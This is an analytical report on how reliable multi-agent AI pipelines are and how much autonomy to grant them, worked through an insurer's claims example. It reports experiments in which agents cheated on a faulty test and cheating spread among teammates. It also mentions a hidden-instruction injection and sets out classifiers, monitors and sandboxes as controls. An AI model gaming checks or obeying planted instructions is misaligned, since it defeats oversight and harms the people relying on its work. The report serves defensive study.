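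Nobody seems to have validated either metric by showing, for example, that systems with higher scores go on to make fewer mistakes. Raza and colleagues propose the scores without such a test. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), a survey of research from August, still describes them as novel. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested security controls, such as limits on each agent's tools, in a medical workflow built on the same broad framework. Evidence that those controls work does not show that TUE or CSS measures anything useful. An insurer could test this by calculating both scores every week for a year and checking whether a fall in either came before a rise in wrong payments.

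Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that agents with equal scores can have different dispositions, which even a sound error rate would not show. One may detect its own uncertainty, while another gives way to any user who sounds confident. They propose replacing rankings with a profile of such traits, and varying the tests so that developers cannot train models to pass a fixed set. The insurer could apply this method with little effort by submitting the same insulin claim twice, once plainly worded and once from a customer who insists that the policy covers medicine. If the assessment agent changes its decision, it has a weakness that its score on ordinary claims did not reveal and that fraudsters would soon discover.

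### A health check for organisations

An organisation's own practices affect how far it can rely on its agents. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) tried to describe these practices in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. Three research teams interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking, aviation and government. The study covers software built with generative AI or containing it, so it is broader than multi-agent systems.

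The practitioners largely agreed on what makes a system trustworthy. It does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish this, and Bosch and colleagues found four approaches:

| Approach | Basis for trust | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Measured results in everyday use | Software that plans airline crews' schedules | Some failures are silent or come to light late |
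| Engineering | Staged tests, reviews and risk analysis | An underwater vehicle that engineers divide into some 250 parts | Test methods lag behind the technology |
| Statistical | Errors within an agreed margin, with monitoring for change | Defence surveillance | Customers struggle to say what margin they accept |
| Containment | Barriers around a model that nobody trusts | A government service whose model never sees raw personal data | Extra infrastructure is expensive |

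The underwater vehicle shows why engineers insist on extending autonomy in stages. A team gave the five-million-dollar vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a test tank or similar controlled setting, it strayed off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency stop had to end the run. In an internal test of the defence team's system, hidden instructions made it talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only remedy was a full reset that erased everything it had learned.

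An organisation may use several of these approaches at once. The insurer uses containment in its payment gateway, the engineering approach in its trial on old claims, and the operational approach in its record of complaints. If it accepts one wrong payment in 1,000 and watches for changes in that rate, it is also using the statistical approach.

The health check has eight dimensions. Five concern the system: how much authority the AI has, how the organisation tests it, how well the organisation protects and documents its data, how it isolates the AI, and whether anyone can trace and understand decisions. The other three cover governance, human oversight and whether staff keep their skills. Each dimension has five levels, but a higher level is not always better. Bosch and colleagues refuse to combine the levels into a single score.

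Bosch and colleagues look instead for a match between the AI's authority and the testing, data protection, isolation and oversight that support it. Their alignment hypothesis is that this match matters. An insurer that let agents redesign its claims process while managers glanced at the results once a month would be taking too much risk. An insurer that built a second, independent AI to check an agent that only drafts greetings would be paying for protection it did not need.

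The same level can mean different things in different industries. Bosch and colleagues place a maker of driver-assistance software and the crew-planning company at the same middle level for testing. That level may be enough for the planners, who can correct a bad schedule after someone complains. It is plainly not enough for the car engineers, who aim for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Their architect said of the field, "We don't have trustworthiness at all".

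No one has yet tested whether organisations with a better match have fewer incidents. The levels are categories, so there is no obvious way to calculate how far level 4 for authority exceeds level 2 for testing. Bosch and colleagues concede that some of the highest levels describe practitioners' goals rather than any organisation in the study. Their sample leans towards technical leaders at large companies and includes few people from compliance or law. The health check is most useful as a list of questions for the insurer's directors, who might otherwise increase the agents' authority without asking whether testing has kept up.

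### Measures for the claims pipeline

An insurer can learn most of what it needs from five measures, taken separately for each kind of claim:

| Measure | How to collect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments and wrong rejections per 1,000 claims | Experienced handlers decide a random sample again without seeing the agents' answers | Mistakes that the handlers make too |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers stop | The insurer mixes false claims into their work | Errors unlike the planted ones |
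| Share of claims in which handlers open the original form | Logs | Whether they read it carefully |
| Share of wrong triage records that the assessment agent questions | Planted mistakes in the triage records | Mistakes that both agents would make |
| Number of decisions in 100 that staff expect the agents to get right | A short survey every six months | Whether staff act on their answers |

The survey question asks for a number so that the insurer can compare the answer directly with its audit:

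trust gap = correct decisions staff expect − correct decisions the audit finds

Suppose handlers expect the agents to get 99 food claims in 100 right, and the audit finds 95. The gap is +4, so the handlers trust the agents too much. For flood claims they expect 80 and the audit finds 90. That gap is −10, so they are probably wasting time checking flood claims when they could be checking food claims. The insurer should also ask its directors how many claims they expect the agents to get right, since directors set the agents' limits and may never open a claim.

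The organisation should also avoid averaging the gaps across claim types. If food and flood claims were equally common, staff would expect 89.5 correct decisions in 100 and the audit would find 92.5. The combined gap of −3 would make staff look slightly too cautious and hide that they were missing errors in food claims.

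## Whether reliable agents make a reliable system

An insurer that has audited every agent separately still has to work out how reliable the whole pipeline is. Some designers would certify each agent and calculate the system's reliability from the results, much as an engineer estimates how often a machine will break down from the failure rates of its parts. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, for example, would each cover one agent. This approach reduces testing, because the insurer can use a certified triage agent in several pipelines and replace it without retesting everything.

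Other researchers trust only tests of the assembled system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, argues that checking components cannot replace checking the system, because accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. For example, when the insurer paid the two housemates for the same spoiled food, each agent had handled its own claim correctly. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) similarly argues that building one well-behaved model at a time is not enough once agents collaborate.

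### Adding up error rates

Suppose a claim passes through five agents in turn, and each is right 98 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and no agent corrects another's mistake, the chance that all five are right is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98^5 ≈ 0.904

Of 10,000 claims a year, about 960 would go wrong somewhere. For the pipeline to be right 99 per cent of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

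Whether the five agents fail independently has a limited effect on the pipeline's accuracy. If all five failed on exactly the same claims, the pipeline would be right 98 per cent of the time, and if no two ever failed on the same claim, it would be right 90 per cent of the time. The certificates therefore guarantee the insurer at least 90 per cent accuracy, provided that each agent does as well in the pipeline as in its test. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that condition holds. An assessment agent that is right 98 per cent of the time on records that people prepared may be right much less often on records that a triage agent wrote.

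Independence matters a great deal when one agent checks another's work. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If they share the same blind spots, both miss 10 per cent, and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between:

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

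| Correlation (ρ) | Share that both miss | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of errors that get through, and the correlation is probably stronger among agents built on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes for the group. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese summary of those experiments, reports that agents built on the same model behaved much alike and made similar choices at key points.

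*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making systems reliable through redundancy and consensus instead of improving each agent. Voting works well against errors that vary from run to run, such as a misread digit, but doesn't help when every copy makes the same error, such as misreading a date format. An insurer with two checkers can test whether they tend to miss the same errors by giving both the same 1,000 planted errors and counting how many get past both.

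### A 2025 study of why multi-agent systems fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early attempt to classify these failures from evidence. They read more than 200 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven multi-agent frameworks. They built their categories from what they found in the traces instead of starting with a list. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the resulting shares:

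| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | An ambiguous prompt or a badly defined role |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | One agent ignores what another told it |
| Task verification | 21.30% | Nobody properly checks the finished work |

Many of these failures began with the people who wrote the agents' instructions and roles. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is flawed. The percentages show how the failures divided among causes, but not how many a better structure would have prevented.

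The collection later grew to 1,642 traces, with 14 kinds of failure. A language model labelled traces, and its labels matched the experts' 94 per cent of the time.

Later researchers have mostly applied or extended the scheme instead of repeating the study. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied it to failed runs of a system in which one agent can consult a stronger model. On coding tasks, poor verification was still common, and agents often ignored the advice. *MAADBench* (2026) had to add two categories, one for errors that cascade from an earlier failure and one for the weaknesses of a single agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identified failures that arise only when agents serve different principals.

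The original categories also miss many failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared them with failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63 per cent fell into types with no counterpart in the 2025 scheme. That figure depends on how the researchers matched the two lists, and when they examined 50 cases individually, they agreed with the matching in only 36. The categories remain useful as a checklist, but an insurer should not base its testing budget on percentages from 2025.

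### Cascading errors and drift from the goal

In a cascade, an agent takes an earlier agent's mistake as evidence. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied cascades by intercepting messages between agents and dropping, delaying, duplicating or altering them. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, about 80 per cent ended in failure.

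About one in five of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. Among failures where part of a message was missing, the share was about three in four, because an incomplete message can still read normally. Structured handoffs would expose many of these gaps.

Agents arranged in a flat structure succeeded in 53 per cent of the runs with faults, compared with about 3 per cent for agents in a sequence or a hierarchy. The flat structure helped mainly because the agent making the final decision could often get the evidence by another path. Almost all of the gap came from faults in passing evidence to that agent. At the other two points Zhou and colleagues tested, the structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points, so a company whose messages usually fail elsewhere would gain little from a flat design.

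In matched runs, switching to the flat structure fixed 19 to 27 per cent of failures, while switching models fixed at most 4.5 per cent. This is good evidence that better agents do not solve the problem of lost messages, since a model cannot use a message it does not receive. The study excluded mistakes in the models' own reasoning, where a better model would presumably help more.

The insurer could have an ordinary program copy the incident date from the original form to its assessment agent, which would give the agent a second path to the date without showing it the form. The second path must be separate from the first, because Zhou and colleagues found that agents could not recover the evidence when the same fault had reached every source of it.

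Handoffs can also change the goal. Suppose the coordinator instructs the triage agent to settle the storm claims today, but to ring the customer before rejecting a claim because of an unclear date. The triage agent passes on only "settle the storm claims today". The assessment agent then rejects the unclear claims, even though it has followed the instruction it received exactly. If each handoff preserves such a condition 95 per cent of the time, the condition remains after five handoffs only 77 per cent of the time. The insurer can prevent this by having software attach the original instruction, unchanged, to every handoff, and by checking the final letter against it.

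### False consensus

Agents that discuss a case can agree on a wrong answer even when their combined evidence is enough to reach the right one. Suppose three agents review a claim for fraud. All three know that the customer has claimed twice this month. Only agent A knows that her street lost power twice, and only agent B knows that she withdrew the first claim. If they mainly discuss the facts they all know, all three will probably call the claim suspicious. A manager may then trust the unanimous decision more than she would trust a single agent's decision.

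In Anthropic's experiments, most groups of agents had trouble combining facts that different members held. 冷眸 reports that the groups chose the best option at most about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. Making the agents more sceptical led them to dismiss correct objections, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which a correct minority view was dropped because other agents criticised it. The insurer could have each agent record its facts and its answer before it reads the other agents'. Giving one agent all the facts would be even simpler, if privacy and security allow it.

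Groups also do worse when each person has their own agent than when one agent serves everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found this in all four of its simulated settings, where people shared something such as a computing budget or a group food order. Some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about what they wanted. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities helped. In the food orders, it helped to stop agents from ordering until they had read their messages.

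Teams can still do far more than the same agents working separately. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, whereas agents working independently found 21. The team generated about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the core folders that both searched, the cost per flaw was about the same. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the team did more than repeat the independent search. This kind of work divides easily, because one agent can search a file without knowing what another has found.

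### How cheating spread among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that agents behave differently in teams. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, and Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

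Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent that cheated typically wrote code to recognise the faulty test and return the expected answer.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where software labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

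Many agents copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. An accepted cheat suggests that the system permits cheating, and its code shows a method that works. Rejection removes that sign of permission but leaves the code in the record, where it may be the only code that passes the faulty test. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

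In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (about a third) also cheated. Anyone who certified the reviewer separately would have rated it excellent and missed this problem. Deleting rejected work from the agents' shared files, while keeping a copy for auditors, might help, but Vaid has not tested this.

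Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Part of that gap could be due to neighbouring agents facing problems that were equally tempting to cheat on, so the experiments that changed only the shared record are better evidence of causation.

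Warnings worked if they came early. After an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was already recorded as accepted.

Starting with a new agent also reduced cheating. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Starting each claim with an empty context therefore probably limits how far bad habits spread.

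Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a model's behaviour in one kind of team may not carry over to another. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

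A similar problem could easily occur in insurance. Suppose a validator wrongly demands a receipt number for every food claim, although many shops do not print one. One triage agent invents a number, and the validator marks the claim as complete. If other triage agents use completed claims as examples, many may start inventing numbers too.

### Testing the whole system by breaking it

An insurer's sandbox tests can expose such problems if they include deliberate faults. Netflix made this approach well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down parts of its service at random. *MA-Mesh* (2026) applies the idea to agents by stopping some of them, altering their prompts and corrupting their messages, first separately and then all together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each fault with the response that a sound system should give. Applied to the claims pipeline, its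 tests might look like this:

| Fault | How the insurer causes it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Slow agent | Delay the triage agent's reply | The coordinator tries again, then alerts a person |
| Wrong content | Change the incident date in a triage record | A checker rejects the record |
| Malformed message | Remove the policy number | The receiving software returns an error |
| Crash | Stop the assessment agent halfway through | The coordinator gives the claim to another copy |
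| Hidden instruction | Add a request for money to a receipt | The agents ignore it |
| False agreement | Make two agents endorse the same wrong answer | An independent checker catches it |

Vaid's results suggest another test, in which the insurer puts an accepted shortcut into the shared record and sees whether other agents copy it.

The number of tests grows quickly. A pipeline with four handoffs and six kinds of fault has 24 single faults and 276 pairs of faults. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the insurer might repeat each test 30 times, which takes 720 runs for the single faults and 8,280 for the pairs. It would also have to repeat many of these tests after changing a model.

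Someone must then judge the results, which is hard for both AI judges and people. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that runs with wrong results often finish without an error signal, and that AI judges can disagree about the cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people familiar with agent systems traced failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They had to settle the disputed cases by discussion.

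Even an expensive set of tests covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can disturb messages, model calls and tool calls but cannot yet inject faults in memory or coordination. Agents can reach a false consensus even when every message arrives intact. The pipeline could pass every test in the table and still pay both housemates. An insurer with a limited budget should start by testing handoffs where a payment or rejection depends on a single source of evidence.

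### A thousand agents and a proof checker

Anthropic has shown that a very large team of agents can produce a correct result when a strong check covers everything they make. In September 2026, dozens of its agents, with direction from a researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The Prove2Me platform solved this with a shared map of which statements still needed a proof and which were ready to work on.

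In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. The comparison does not show what the extra agents contributed, because the team also had a newer model and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

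The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A helper could therefore be wrong most of the time without putting a false step into the finished proof. The agents in Vaid's study also had an automatic check, but it was faulty, and cheating spread through it. Insurance has nothing like Lean, because a program can confirm that a payment matches an approval but cannot prove that a customer's food spoiled.

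Anthropic did not rely on the agents' good behaviour for safety either. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions. Martin and colleagues write that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

Anthropic also encountered a failure that tests of one agent would never reveal. It had to stop or restart more than half of the runs in which 100 agents shared one machine, because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It solved the problem by giving each agent a small virtual machine.

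### Consequences for limits, reviewers, records and roles

This evidence supports limits on the whole system, such as the insurer's daily payment cap, which holds whether its agents fail separately or together. Automatic checks need more care, because if a check accepts bad work, a whole team of agents can learn to produce more of it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and the insurer could likewise hide some of its validators from the agents.

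Correcting an agent's decision may be too late if other agents have already copied it. A human reviewer who finds an invented receipt number should have the example removed from shared files and the validator repaired. She should also not rely only on the agents' conclusions, since three agents that agree may all have missed the same fact.

The evidence gives most reason to doubt track records that an agent earned alone. A model that cheated in 7 per cent of solo runs cheated in 94 per cent of cases after it saw a teammate succeed by cheating. The insurer should therefore keep a record for each pipeline as well as for each agent, and require fresh tests whenever a pipeline gets a new agent or a new shared memory.

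Shared roles help when they give a team a leader or clear priorities, as Paliskara and colleagues found. Separating duties helps only to the extent that the agents have different blind spots. Security engineers who assume that no component deserves trust can cite the Fermat proof, although it still depended on Lean being correct.

Certifying individual agents is still a useful first filter. An assessment agent that gets one claim in five wrong on clean records will not do better on messy ones, and the insurer can discover that error rate in an afternoon, before paying for thousands of tests of the whole pipeline.

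## How much autonomy to grant, and what limits cost

An insurer can estimate from testing how often its pipeline fails, but someone must still decide how often the agents should stop and wait for a person. If they stop too often, customers wait for money while claims handlers confirm decisions that were already right. If they stop too rarely, a misread policy or a forged receipt can cost a lot before anyone notices.

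The harm from too little autonomy is easier to overlook. A wrong payment appears in the accounts, but nobody records that a claim sat in a queue for three days after an agent could have settled it. A manager who has to explain only the wrong payments will probably set the limits too tight.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs:

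chance the action is harmful × loss if it is × chance the check catches it > cost of the check

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $10,000, the expected loss is $10 per action. The money figures are illustrative, but the catch rates below come from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the planted dangerous commands, so a person's check would avert $1.36 of the loss per action. The classifier stopped 89 per cent, which would avert $8.90. If an employee's time costs $1 a minute, the person's check pays for itself only if it takes less than about 80 seconds.

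The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still let 11 per cent of the harmful actions through. That leaves an expected loss of $1.10 per action, and a company might add a person to catch some of the actions the classifier misses. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent of those it caught. At 5.2 per cent, the second check averts about $0.06 per action, compared with about $0.15 if people stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands too. That $0.06 pays for less than four seconds of an employee's time.

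| Check | Averted per action if the loss is $10,000 | Averted per action if the loss is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $1.36 | $136 |
| Classifier alone | $8.90 | $890 |
| Person added after the classifier | $0.06 | $5.70 |

With $1 million at stake, the second check is worth almost six minutes of someone's time. This estimate is based on only six commands, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $12. An employee who spent six minutes on one command would also probably notice more than testers who clicked through dozens.

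The cost of a check includes the good actions it stops:

cost of the check = cost of running it + chance of a false alarm × cost of each false alarm

Suppose each wrongly blocked action takes a developer ten minutes to sort out, at a cost of $10. At the 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary work, false alarms would cost $0.04 per action. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's intention was clear but the extent of the permission was not. BestHub's summary of it, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that false alarms rose from 9.2 per cent on low-risk tasks to 34.8 per cent on high-risk ones. At the higher rate, they would cost $3.48 per action. The classifier would still be worth having against a $10,000 loss, but against a $1,000 loss it would cost about four times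 what it averted.

A check also cannot stop actions that bypass it. BestHub reports that, in the evaluation, 36.8 per cent of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode treats many file edits as safe. If harmful actions bypassed the classifier at the same rate, a check that catches 89 per cent of the harmful actions it reviews would stop only about 56 per cent of all harmful actions.

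An organisation rarely knows exactly how likely an action is to cause harm, but it can work out how likely harm must be for a check to be worth its cost. If each harmful action would lose $10,000, a $1 check that catches 13.6 per cent of them saves more than it costs when more than about one action in 1,360 is harmful. A manager who cannot estimate the true rate may still be confident that it is well above or below that threshold.

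The rule relies on averages, which are a poor guide when one loss could ruin the company. A small firm that would go bankrupt after losing $1 million cannot spread that loss over its next million actions. If an agent's action could cause such a loss, the firm should pay for more checking than the rule suggests, or prevent the agent from taking the action.

### Limits that make autonomy affordable

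Limiting what an agent can do can increase how much it may safely do without asking. If the $10,000 loss was a payment to a fraudster and the insurer caps automatic payments at $500, the expected loss falls from $10 to $0.50 per payment. A person who stops 13.6 per cent of bad payments would then avert about $0.07 per payment, so the insurer can let the agent make payments within the cap alone.

Keeping work reversible has the same effect. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started a Claude Code agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning Zhou found three proposed code changes waiting. Engineers review such proposals before using them, so poor ones would have wasted some computing time and an hour or two of reading. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands, such as those that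 delete whole folders.

However, someone has to maintain these limits. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If an engineer spends two hours connecting a sandboxed agent to a new weather service, and each use then avoids a one-minute approval, the work breaks even after 120 uses. For a service that the agent needs twice a year, keeping the approval takes less time.

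### How much autonomy Claude Code users grant

Few organisations calculate any of this, so it is useful to know what people actually do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and data from Claude Code, including a sample of about 500,000 sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them. The tool calls covered many industries, but the researchers could not tell which calls belonged to the same job. The Claude Code sessions were complete but overwhelmingly about programming.

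People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a message and stopping.

Anthropic suggests that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the default settings require approval, and some new users may not have found how to turn it off. People who distrusted Claude may also have left before their 750th session, which would raise average trust among those who stayed.

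Users' interruptions of Claude are weak evidence of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions were because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users left more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

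Customers' own agents showed a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of all the actions appeared irreversible, so most mistakes could be undone. That share would be higher at a company whose agents make payments all day.

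### Whether models could handle more

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. This growth was smooth, but if better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped when new models came out. Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

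The smoothness argument has a weakness. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, notes that the longest turns became shorter when the number of users doubled early in 2026, then recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. One recovery is weak evidence, but better models would produce this kind of change. A 45-second turn may also just reflect a small request.

Anthropic compares its figures with an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI capabilities. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic accepts that the two are not directly comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. The success rate matters more than this difference. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful in programming if tests identify the failures. An insurer could not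 leave such an agent to decide claims, because finding its mistakes would take nearly as much expertise as deciding the claims.

Later data support part of the claim more strongly. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so the product's settings evidently caused much of the earlier stopping. This does not establish that the longer runs produced better work.

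The user's knowledge also affects how much an agent can do alone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20 per cent of decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with at least intermediate expertise. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the link may be weaker than it appears. Even so, an insurer might gain more by having an experienced claims manager write the agents' instructions than by removing a checkpoint.

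Open-ended work is the hardest case for the overhang claim. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could independently discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, describes how the company's employees progress from fixing a button that someone has reported broken, to investigating a slow network, to deciding what the team should build next. The evidence for granting agents more autonomy is good for fixing the button, where someone has specified the goal and a test can confirm the result, but much weaker for deciding what to build next.

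### What people's involvement costs

Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposals to change shared code). Adopters may have been more productive to begin with, and a developer can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller proposals. Any real gain came from people waiting less, since the classifier still checked the agents. At the software company Gusto, the classifier blocked something in about 10 per cent of one team's sessions.

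Companies that use auto mode still keep people involved where a mistake would be serious. Vorwerck reports that a Gusto engineer verifies by hand each action Claude takes on live infrastructure. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, requires approval before Claude messages other people. These choices are close to what the decision rule would produce, although nobody seems to have calculated them.

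Google DeepMind lets AI write most of its code but gives it full autonomy over only a small share of that work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people remained involved even where AI was automating parts of the work. 无限研究所's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that by September AI was making 91.3 per cent of code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code were fully autonomous. People steered or contributed to the rest of those requests.

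"Fully autonomous" here means that people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions, so the 88 per cent includes both changes that took three short messages and changes that an engineer largely rewrote. The figure does not measure how much of that involvement was necessary or how much time it took, but it does show that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of its autonomy.

AI can speed up work without doing it alone. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

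The effect may be larger at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

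### Settings for each agent in the claims pipeline

The insurer can apply the decision rule to each kind of action its agents take. The figures below are again illustrative. They assume that a reviewer costs $1 a minute and catches 60 per cent of errors. This assumed catch rate is far higher than that of Anthropic's testers because the reviewer sees fewer cases and has time to read them.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Cost of a person's check | Harm averted | Worth it? |
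|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent records an incident date | 1 in 50 | $100 | $1 | $1.20 | Barely |
| The same, after software has compared the date with power-cut records | 1 in 250 | $100 | $1 | $0.24 | No |
| Assessment agent rejects a claim | 1 in 20 | $400 | $4 | $12 | Yes |
| Payment agent pays $180 for food | 1 in 1,000 | $180 | $1 | $0.11 | No |
| Payment agent pays $20,000 for flood damage | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $5 | $12 | Yes |
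| Coordinator starts using changed rules | 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $60 | $120 | Yes |

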